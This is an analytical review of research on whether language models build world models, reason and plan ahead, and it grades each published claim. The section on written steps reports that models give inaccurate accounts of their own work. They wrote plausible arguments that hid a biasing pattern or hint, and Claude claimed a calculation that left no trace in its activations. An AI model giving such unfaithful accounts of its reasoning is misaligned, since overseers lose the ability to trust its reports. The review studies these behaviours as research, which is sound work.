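A static vector for "chest" is the same before and after someone takes the key out of the chest, so it can't record that the chest is now empty. Much of Barenholtz's objection therefore doesn't apply to changing situations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied such situations with BART and T5, two models that had learned from ordinary text by restoring missing passages. The researchers trained the models further on two simple kinds of text, then looked for the current state of each object in the models' activations.

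One kind of text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from a text-based game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. BART and T5 process the whole passage before generating output, so the activation for "the first beaker has 2 green" can reflect a later instruction to drain that beaker. Linear probes decode the objects' final state from these activations.

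| What the probe or rule got right | T5 | Best untrained network | Assuming nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single beakers | 75.5% | 64.9% | 62.7% |
| All beakers at once | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Single objects and pairs in the game | 96.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| The whole state of the game | 53.8% | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The models tracked changes, but poorly by human standards, as the 14.3% for a full set of beakers shows. Li and colleagues acknowledged this.

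They also tested whether the models used the information. They wrote two passages that began with the same list, then emptied the first beaker in one passage and the second beaker in the other. In the activations from the first passage, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the matching ones from the other passage. No text had produced this combination, but it should represent two empty beakers. A model that relies on this representation should stop suggesting instructions that use either beaker. After the swap, T5's instructions avoided both beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original passages. BART's rate rose from at most 20.4% to 57.7%.

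This is better evidence of a world model than the map in Llama 2, because the researchers changed the state and predicted what the model would then write, including sensible actions and not just the word "empty". However, the texts involved a handful of objects, and the team used computer-generated instructions for the swap. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) later used the same beaker texts but judged models by their predictions instead of using probes, and its results contradicted those of Li and colleagues. Adding the true state to the training text markedly improved the models' predictions, so the models had probably been tracking the state only partially.

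### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of space in a small version of Llama 3.2. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to identify the relation. The probes were almost perfect, but the sentences contain the word "above", and a static embedding of that word might do as well. The team did not report such a baseline.

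If the model represents space consistently, adding the direction for "above" to the direction for "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the model's full activations, the sum and the actual direction were about 67 degrees apart, on average, across the four diagonals. When the researchers kept only the few dimensions that best captured the spatial relations, the gap shrank to 6 degrees. So the relations combine as expected in a small part of the activations, but the full activations also contain a good deal of other information that doesn't follow the pattern.

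The team then added each direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was:

| Direction added | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Above, below, left | 100% each |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

Tehenan and colleagues concluded from the overall rate of 74.3% that the model uses its spatial representation. But they counted an answer as correct if it contained the matching word, so the intervention may only have made the model more likely to write "left". A better question would have an answer that depends on the object's position without naming it. For example, they could ask whether a cup would stay dry under a dripping ceiling. A model that uses the position should change its answer if the cup moves from above the table to below it. The study also covered only fixed positions, not movement.

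### The object on the table

By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering LeCun's question about movement, including some whose underlying models had learned only from text. Current models answer it easily, but the early text-only models are the fairer test of his claim. The early version of GPT-4 that stacked the eggs and the laptop, which was reportedly trained only on text, had evidently learned something about how objects support one another.

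LeCun's claim would be wrong even if these models were only repeating something they had read, because he said that the information was not in any text. If they worked the answer out instead, text contained enough information for them to do so. Stories often describe waiters carrying trays and ships carrying cargo, even if they don't explain why the glasses and crates move too.

A correct answer to LeCun's question about an object on a moving table doesn't show that a model has a world model, because his interview and the many discussions of it now give the answer in text. A model could have learned to reply "it moves too" without representing a table or an object. Asking about a lamp fixed to the wall above the table, or a cloth that someone pulls out from under a plate, would make recall less likely but would still test only behaviour.

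A convincing test would resemble the beaker experiment. Researchers would tell a model that a cup is on a table, that a lamp is on the wall, and that someone has pushed the table to the window. They would find the representation of the table's location, change it from the window to the door, and check that the model's answers now place the cup by the door and the lamp where it was. Neither the beaker experiment nor the work on spatial directions included an object that moves because the thing it rests on moves.

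LeCun later made a different argument for a similar conclusion. He estimated in March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as a text of 2 × 10¹³ bytes that would take 170,000 years to read. He concluded that most of what people learn comes from observing and interacting with the world, "not through language". This may well be true of people, but it doesn't show that any particular fact is missing from text. Much of what a child sees also repeats from one second to the next.

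### Does good prediction require understanding?

Sutskever and Hinton were right that learning to predict text can make a model represent some of the reality behind the text. BART and T5, which were trained to restore missing words, learned to track the contents of beakers well enough for the swap to work. But Sutskever's claim that good prediction *means* understanding the underlying reality is wrong as a general rule. The taxi network found excellent routes despite having an incoherent model of Manhattan, and the orbit network predicted positions well without having learned Newton's law of gravity.

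No evidence could count against the claim if its defenders treated every sign of missing understanding as a failure of prediction. For example, they could say that these networks did not predict well enough, since a few detours exposed the taxi network's flaws.

Sutskever also rejected the contrast between statistics and understanding. He told Patel that to compress the statistics of text, a model has to grasp what in the world creates them. Barenholtz's results partly support him. Word statistics do contain a rough map of the world, so "superficial statistics" and "a representation of the world" are less opposed than Gurnee and Tegmark's question implies. But static embeddings get that map just from which words occur together, and few people would say that they understand geography. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically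 worse than people". A model that had grasped the reality behind its training text should generalise better than that, though Sutskever did not withdraw his earlier claim.

### Grades

The claims by Tehenan and colleagues and by Barenholtz came after 2024, so they are not in the table.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text cannot teach a model that an object moves with the table it rests on (LeCun, 2022) | Failed | Models trained only on text learned to answer the question. Whether they recalled or inferred the answer, it came from text. |
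| Predicting text well requires understanding what lies behind it (Sutskever and Hinton, 2023) | Held in part | Prediction can produce representations of the situation, but some networks predict very well without a coherent model of their world. |
| Chatbots understand (Hinton, 2023) | Not testable as stated | He did not say what a chatbot without understanding would do differently. |
| Llama 2 holds places and dates in linear form (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) | Held | Linear probes read them from all its sizes, and Barenholtz reproduced the result for the 7B model. |
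| Llama 2 has basic ingredients of a world model (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) | Held in part | It holds more geographical detail than static word embeddings, but much of the probes' accuracy comes from sorting by country or century, and there is little evidence that the model uses coordinates. |
| BART and T5 represent the changing state of objects and use it when they write (Li and colleagues, 2021) | Held | Swapping the representation of one beaker changed the models' instructions as predicted. The authors claimed only approximate tracking in simple situations. |

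## Do language models reason, or recombine what they have seen?

Reasoning means getting from the facts to a conclusion through intermediate steps, which takes more than keeping track of which beaker is empty. In 2022 two groups reported that large models could reason if they wrote the steps down. In 2023 and 2024 researchers responded that the models only matched new problems to pieces of old ones.

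### Letting the model show its working

The usual way to test a model in 2022 was to show it a few solved examples and then ask a question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps to eight such examples. One example asked how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and its answer included the step "5 + 6 = 11" instead of giving only "11". On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, this raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

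Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the working helped. When the model wrote a row of dots before the answer instead, it did no better than when it answered directly, so extra computing time alone was not enough. Writing the working after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit did not come just from retrieving relevant knowledge. The team also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the correct answer, and found sound working in 48.

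Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and simply added the words "Let's think step by step". They mainly used a version of GPT-3:

| Test | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps (MultiArith) | 22.7% | 79.3% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| Is a coin still heads up after up to four flips? | 53.8% | 87.8% |
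| Which of three shuffled objects does someone hold? | 29.7% | 52.9% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 64.0% |

The paper's headline figures show slightly larger gains, but they come from an answer format in which GPT-3 got only 12.8% of the coin questions right without the extra words, when guessing would get 50%. The extra words helped with problems that take several steps, but not with common-sense questions, which mostly need knowledge. OpenAI had trained this GPT-3 to follow instructions, but PaLM showed a similar gain on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

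Neither paper examined a model's inner workings. Wei and colleagues put "elicits reasoning" in their title but left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". They were more confident that written steps helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more, which they called an emergent property of scale. Two years later Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, scored 85.3% on GSM8K with written steps. Size had mattered for the models of 2022, but better training could make up for having fewer weights.

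### What one pass through the network can compute

Theorists have a good explanation of why writing out intermediate steps helps. Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design with a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all tokens at once, so a step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. A longer problem has more tokens, but the number of layers stays the same.

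William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that calculates with limited precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of a fixed depth. The number of gates in these circuits may grow as a power of the input's length, and each gate can check whether at least a set number of its inputs are on.

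Following shuffled cups almost certainly lies outside this class. Suppose a list describes n shuffles of five cups and the question is where each cup ends up. A person would apply the shuffles one at a time, in n steps. A network can be quicker. Its first layer could merge shuffles 1 and 2 into a single shuffle, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, and the next layer could merge the results. This takes about

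log₂ n layers,

which is 3 for 8 shuffles and 10 for 1,024. For any fixed number of layers, some list is too long, unless there is a shortcut that most theorists believe impossible. With four cups or fewer, a shortcut does exist.

Writing down intermediate results removes the limit. If the model writes the order of the cups after each shuffle, it only has to apply one shuffle to the last line to get the next. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a second paper that transformers can solve such problems if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of that length, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Dots allow more calculation in parallel, and Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers that could use them this way. But dots don't remove the limit, because they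 don't record intermediate results.

The theorem can't explain why a large model fails on a short problem, because ten layers could in principle handle a thousand shuffles and large models have dozens of layers. It also describes what a model could do with the best possible weights, which training may never find.

### Fragments of solved problems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found failures on short problems. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing on larger ones. Multiplication is in TC⁰, and Dziri and colleagues noted that theory did not rule out any of their tasks.

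Dziri's team broke each calculation into a graph of small operations. To work out 7 × 49, for example, you multiply 7 by 9, write 3, carry 6, multiply 7 by 4 and add the 6. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. The team also kept training GPT-3 long after its scores had levelled off, hoping for grokking, the sudden late improvement seen in small networks. The extra training, which cost $50,000 for one run, made no difference.

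Two further results suggested that GPT-3 was not following the procedure. The chains of operations behind its correct answers had appeared more often in the training data than those behind its wrong ones. Also, 82.3% of its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size it had not been trained on, contained at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers replace multi-step reasoning with "linearized subgraph matching", or fitting together fragments of calculations from their training data.

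This is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 had not learned long multiplication. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-3 had learned instead, because a network with an imperfect general procedure might also do best on the fragments it was trained on most. The researchers acknowledged that they could not see the activations.

Later work showed that the failure came partly from the training method. Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 with written steps and gradually removed them. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, while models trained the ordinary way could not get past four digits. Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues (2025) analyzed a small model trained this way and found that it stored products of pairs of digits and retrieved them later, much as in long multiplication. Neither result shows that a model can multiply numbers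 longer than those in its training data, which was the other part of the criticism.

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and c the chance of getting back on track after one. In the simplest version, the chance of being right after n steps is

sₙ = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c,

which settles at c/(c + ε). With ε at 1% and no recovery, a model is right 37% of the time after 100 steps and less than 1% of the time after 500. They argued that c is tiny because a wrong intermediate result leads to the right answer only by luck.

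But long-run accuracy also depends on c, the recovery rate. With ε still at 1%, a recovery rate of 0.1% gives a long-run accuracy of 9%, and a rate of 10% gives 91%. Models that go back over their own work can notice mistakes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that rewarding a model for correct answers made it write longer and longer chains, in which it sometimes stopped to reconsider a step. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. If mistakes had only accumulated, longer chains should have lowered the score. Dziri and colleagues had themselves recommended methods that let a model refine its output. Their maths was sound, but their doubts about written steps were too general.

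### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, wrote *GSM-Symbolic* out of concern that models had seen the GSM8K questions in training. They turned 100 of the questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that should not affect the answer.

In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

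| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal.

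The drop from new names and numbers, only 0.1 points for GPT-4o, is the least convincing part of the case made by Mirzadeh's team. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected to the statistics, and Mirzadeh's team conceded that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Those four models had trouble with arithmetic, which doesn't show that they failed to understand the problems.

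Most models did much worse on the harder versions, but o1-preview did slightly better with two added conditions than with none, so the table already contained an exception to the general claim. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to produce a long chain of thought before answering.

Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant remarks, which had produced the biggest drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such remarks are ambiguous, since a sensible reader may wonder why a problem would mention that some kiwis are small if they counted like the rest. Apple had not released its questions, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks for 945 problems. These caused almost the same drop as in the original study. When the author kept only the 117 remarks that another model, GPT-5.5, judged truly irrelevant, the drop was between 0 and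 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the GPT-4o of 2024.

The result for GPT-4o matters most, because better training since 2024 can't explain it. But the filter may have favoured remarks that any model can easily ignore, and a second automatic judge often disagreed with the first. Ambiguity also doesn't account for every mistake. For example, o1-preview was given today's prices and told that they were 10% lower last year. It took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

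*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, adding several kinds of disturbance at increasing strength. Distracting text still affected the models, but only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed under it. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that fine-tuning would not easily fix these weaknesses, but it seems to have done so, given how much of the recent progress has come from post-training.

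### Two facts in one pass

The evidence so far is about models' behaviour. Written steps also make it hard to tell what the network contributes, because a model may be copying the form of a worked solution. Researchers have therefore studied questions that need two facts and that the model must answer without writing out steps, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The question doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder.

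Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 recalls Stevie Wonder when completing the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether describing the song's singer strengthened the model's internal signal for Wonder, and whether a stronger signal brought its answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts showed both effects. On average, the evidence was strong that the model recalled the singer but only moderate that it used this to identify his mother. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

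Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason that models fail some two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is". The models tended to identify the performer in the early layers and look up the spouse in later ones. If a model identified him too late, it might already be past the layers that held the second fact. The team took questions that a model had got wrong, copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. In up to 66% of cases, at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is generous because they tried many copies per question, but it suggests that the models often had both facts and ran out of layers. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, this problem is solved because the name then goes through every layer again.

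How often models combine two facts depends on what links them. In a second study from 2024, Yang's team removed questions that a model could answer from word associations alone. When the best models could recall both facts separately, they combined them about 80% of the time if the unnamed link was a country, and about 5% of the time if it was a year.

Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest causal evidence for an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed each part of the path. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it name something that was not a capital. Swapping in places that are not American states also worked, though some of these swaps needed a stronger push. A model that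 had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin could not do this. The second step uses whatever place the first step supplies, as one would expect of reasoning, even if it is only two steps long and a direct association between Dallas and Austin runs alongside it.

### How models add

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that four language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure, like the one taught at school, or a memorised table of sums. Many units in the model each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One might become active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when the first number is even. Each active unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score.

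Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied nearly the same models and found something more orderly. In their account, a model represents a number a by its size together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The model represents numbers on a circle with a period of 10, so a number's position gives its last digit. It adds two numbers by combining their angles. Small networks use this method, called the Clock, for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Models trained on ordinary text use it too.

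The two accounts may describe the same computation. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like an isolated rule if a researcher studies it alone, but like part of a circle if they study all the units together. The Clock and Pizza algorithms turned out to be related in a similar way.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other works out its last digit. If the first puts the sum in the nineties and the second gives a 5, the answer has to be 95. This method also works for sums Claude has never seen, so "recombining what it has seen" is a poor description of it. But a set of partial rules can fail to cover some cases, which may be why models are unreliable with very long numbers.

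### When the written steps are not the real ones

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones and carried the 1, as people do. It had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but had learned to add some other way.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can also leave out what influenced that answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always (A). On new questions, the models then chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding a hint about the answer to the question. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using it 25% of the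 time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything, so the models in these experiments had little need for written reasoning. But a model that can't do a long calculation in one pass has to use what it writes. Anthropic found examples of written reasoning that Claude used and of written reasoning that it didn't. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it said it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Given a hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer to find steps that would lead to it.

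Written steps can therefore improve an answer without being a reliable record of how the model reached it. This weakens the case of both enthusiasts who cite a sensible chain of thought as proof of reasoning and sceptics who cite a mistake in the working as proof that the model did not reason. Dziri's 82.3% shows a mismatch between GPT-3's written working and its answers, but it does not show how GPT-3 reached those answers.

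### What happened by late 2026

Saying that language models cannot solve a kind of problem is different from saying that they solve it without really reasoning. Many arguments moved from one claim to the other. A model failed, the critic inferred that the model could not reason, and readers took this to mean that later models would fail too.

Predictions that language models would fail have held up badly. The AI researcher François Chollet and his colleagues designed the ARC-AGI-2 test to resist memorisation. Each puzzle gives a few examples using coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule they illustrate and apply it. Their May 2025 paper reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

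Mathematics provides even stronger evidence, because nobody can copy the proof of an open problem. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that efficient programs cannot find even slightly better approximations for many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

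On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

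It is partly true, as a sceptic might say, that Claude recombined known methods and Lean rejected the mistakes. But mathematicians also build proofs from known methods, and checking doesn't explain where good ideas come from. Each point in a long proof has far too many possible next steps for a program to try them all, so something has to suggest promising ones. If "recombination" includes finding a new construction that experts had missed for years, it no longer contrasts with reasoning.

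We can't tell from the proofs what kind of process produced them. Nobody appears to have traced the activations behind them, and the methods that gave insight into a quarter of short prompts are far from able to. The finished argument may also be hard to follow. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Experts have had more success with an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which they had unpacked by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

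None of this refutes claims only about the models of 2023 or 2024, so the grades for those claims are based mainly on what researchers found in the models of the time.

### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps greatly improve large models' answers to problems with several steps (Wei and colleagues, 2022) | Held | Other groups repeated the result, and theory explains it. |
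| This benefit emerges only in very large models (Wei and colleagues, 2022) | Held in part | It was true of the models they tested, but much smaller ones later did better than PaLM. |
| Large models are decent reasoners without worked examples (Kojima and colleagues, 2022) | Held | One added phrase brought large gains in two models, and "decent" sets a modest bar. |
| In one pass, a transformer can compute only a limited class of functions, and written steps widen it (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) | Held | Both parts are theorems, though about ideal weights and unlimited problem sizes. |
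| Transformers match fragments of solved problems and do not develop systematic skills (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) | Held in part | It fits GPT-3's failures on larger problems, but a small transformer later learned to multiply by storing and combining partial products. |
| Transformers rapidly fail as the number of steps grows (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) | Held in part | It was true of the models of 2023. The argument assumes that models hardly ever recover from mistakes, and later ones do. |
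| Small changes to a school maths problem sharply lower accuracy (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) | Held in part | New names and numbers had little reliable effect. Irrelevant remarks had a large one, partly because many were ambiguous. |
| The models of 2024 cannot reason logically and only copy steps from training (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) | Failed | Claude 3.5 Haiku combined facts through an intermediate step that researchers could swap, and o1-preview coped with added conditions. The authors offered the claim as a hypothesis. |
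| Fine-tuning will not easily fix these weaknesses (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) | Failed | Later models with more post-training cope with distractions in the same 100 problems. |
| Models sometimes combine two facts without writing the link (Yang and colleagues, 2024) | Held | Lindsey and colleagues confirmed it by intervention in another model. |
| Models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics and no algorithm (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) | Held in part | The partial rules are real, but they may be pieces of a more orderly method. |
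| A written chain of thought can misrepresent why a model gave its answer (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) | Held | Later tests found the same in models trained to reason at length. |

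## Do language models choose words before they write them?

Someone writing a rhyming couplet often chooses the second rhyming word before writing the line that leads to it. A language model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens, so many people assumed that it didn't plan beyond the next one.

Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4, argued in 2023 that it does not plan ahead. They asked it for a short poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* that GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with the ungrammatical "Crowd the across voice his heard I." GPT-4 also failed when it had to change one number in a sum containing 7 × 4 to reach a new total. A person can see that adding a few more sevens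 gives the new total, which requires working out the effect of a change before making it.

Newport's *New Yorker* article *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* (2024, reposted by nhac.vn) quotes the team's explanation that GPT-4 "relies on a local and greedy process of generating the next word". A greedy process takes whatever looks best at the current step and ignores later steps. The team made this claim about GPT-4's inner workings with access only to its output.

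### Later words in a single activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether activations in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, hold information about words after the next one. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The team took the activation for "in", which GPT-J computes before writing "New", and transplanted it into a run on an unrelated prompt. If that run also produced "New York City", the activation must have held information about more than the next word.

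The transplant worked best with prompts trained for the purpose. At the best layers, it matched GPT-J's own choice of the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for guesses based on the previous token alone. The test was somewhat easy because Pal and colleagues used only passages in which GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they gave that token to the second run. The activation had to yield "York", for example, when "New" was already in place. The success rate ranged from 26% for GPT-J's least confident predictions to 95% for its most confident.

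### Preparation or by-product?

An activation might contain information about later words because the model is preparing for them, or only because the information that helps predict the next token also helps predict later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called the first "pre-caching" and the second "breadcrumbs". They separated the two by changing how they trained the models.

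Let ℓᵢ be a model's error when it makes its prediction at position i, and let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at that position. The total error is

ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + ℓ₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) + …

The θs are copies of the same weights, and training adds up the adjustments to all of them. Ordinary training adjusts θ₁ to reduce every loss term, so it rewards computation at position 1 that helps only at position 3. "Myopic" training adjusts θ₁ to reduce only ℓ₁, θ₂ to reduce only ℓ₂, and so on, which removes any reward for preparing for later positions.

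Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation pays. A small network reads a list of random numbers. At each position it must output either the current number or, with probability p,

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

A two-layer network can easily compute one sine as each number arrives, but computing ten at the last moment is hard. Ordinary networks learned to compute the sines as the numbers arrived, even when p was 1% and most of the sines would never be needed. Their scaled error was at most 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for myopic networks. A network that always answers zero would have an error of 1.26.

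The result was very different on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had an average error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version given only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text, and breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit at this size. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion weights, and the team suggested that larger models are "planning for the future" in a way that small ones can't.

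### A rabbit at the end of the line

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected Claude to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to its ending and then picking a last word that rhymed and made sense. Anthropic reports that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

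They traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph. Important parts of the path led to the line break, before the second line had begun. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, and these had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". To check that Claude itself used these features, the team changed them at the line break and let it write the second line:

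| Change at the line break | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| "Rabbit" suppressed | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| "Green" injected | A sensible line that ends in "green" and does not rhyme |

The same changes at any other token had no effect on the last word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like", and the comparison disappeared when the planned word was "habit" instead.

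Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal more than the word.

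The 70% measures how often Claude follows a planted word, not how often it plans by itself. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word. Still, the experiment is good causal evidence that one commercial model sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that leads to it. This report doesn't grade the experiment because it dates from after 2024.

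### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit experiment, on which Ameisen had also worked, into a general definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, at least two tokens later.
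- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write something before the word that makes the word fit.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation to help produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

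Hanna and Ameisen reject the idea that a model must be planning if a probe can read its future words. A program that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 isn't planning, even though its next numbers are perfectly predictable and a probe could read them. Pal and colleagues did not describe their own finding as planning.

The meaning of Wu's result also depends on the definition of planning. Suppose a model represents "accountant" early and so writes "an" instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen would count this as backward planning. Wu and colleagues would call it a breadcrumb, because the representation already helps predict the next token and a myopic model could learn it. The small gap in GPT-2 is therefore evidence against preparation that makes the next-token prediction worse, but not against the kind of planning found in Claude.

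### One word ahead

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and those in between improved with size.

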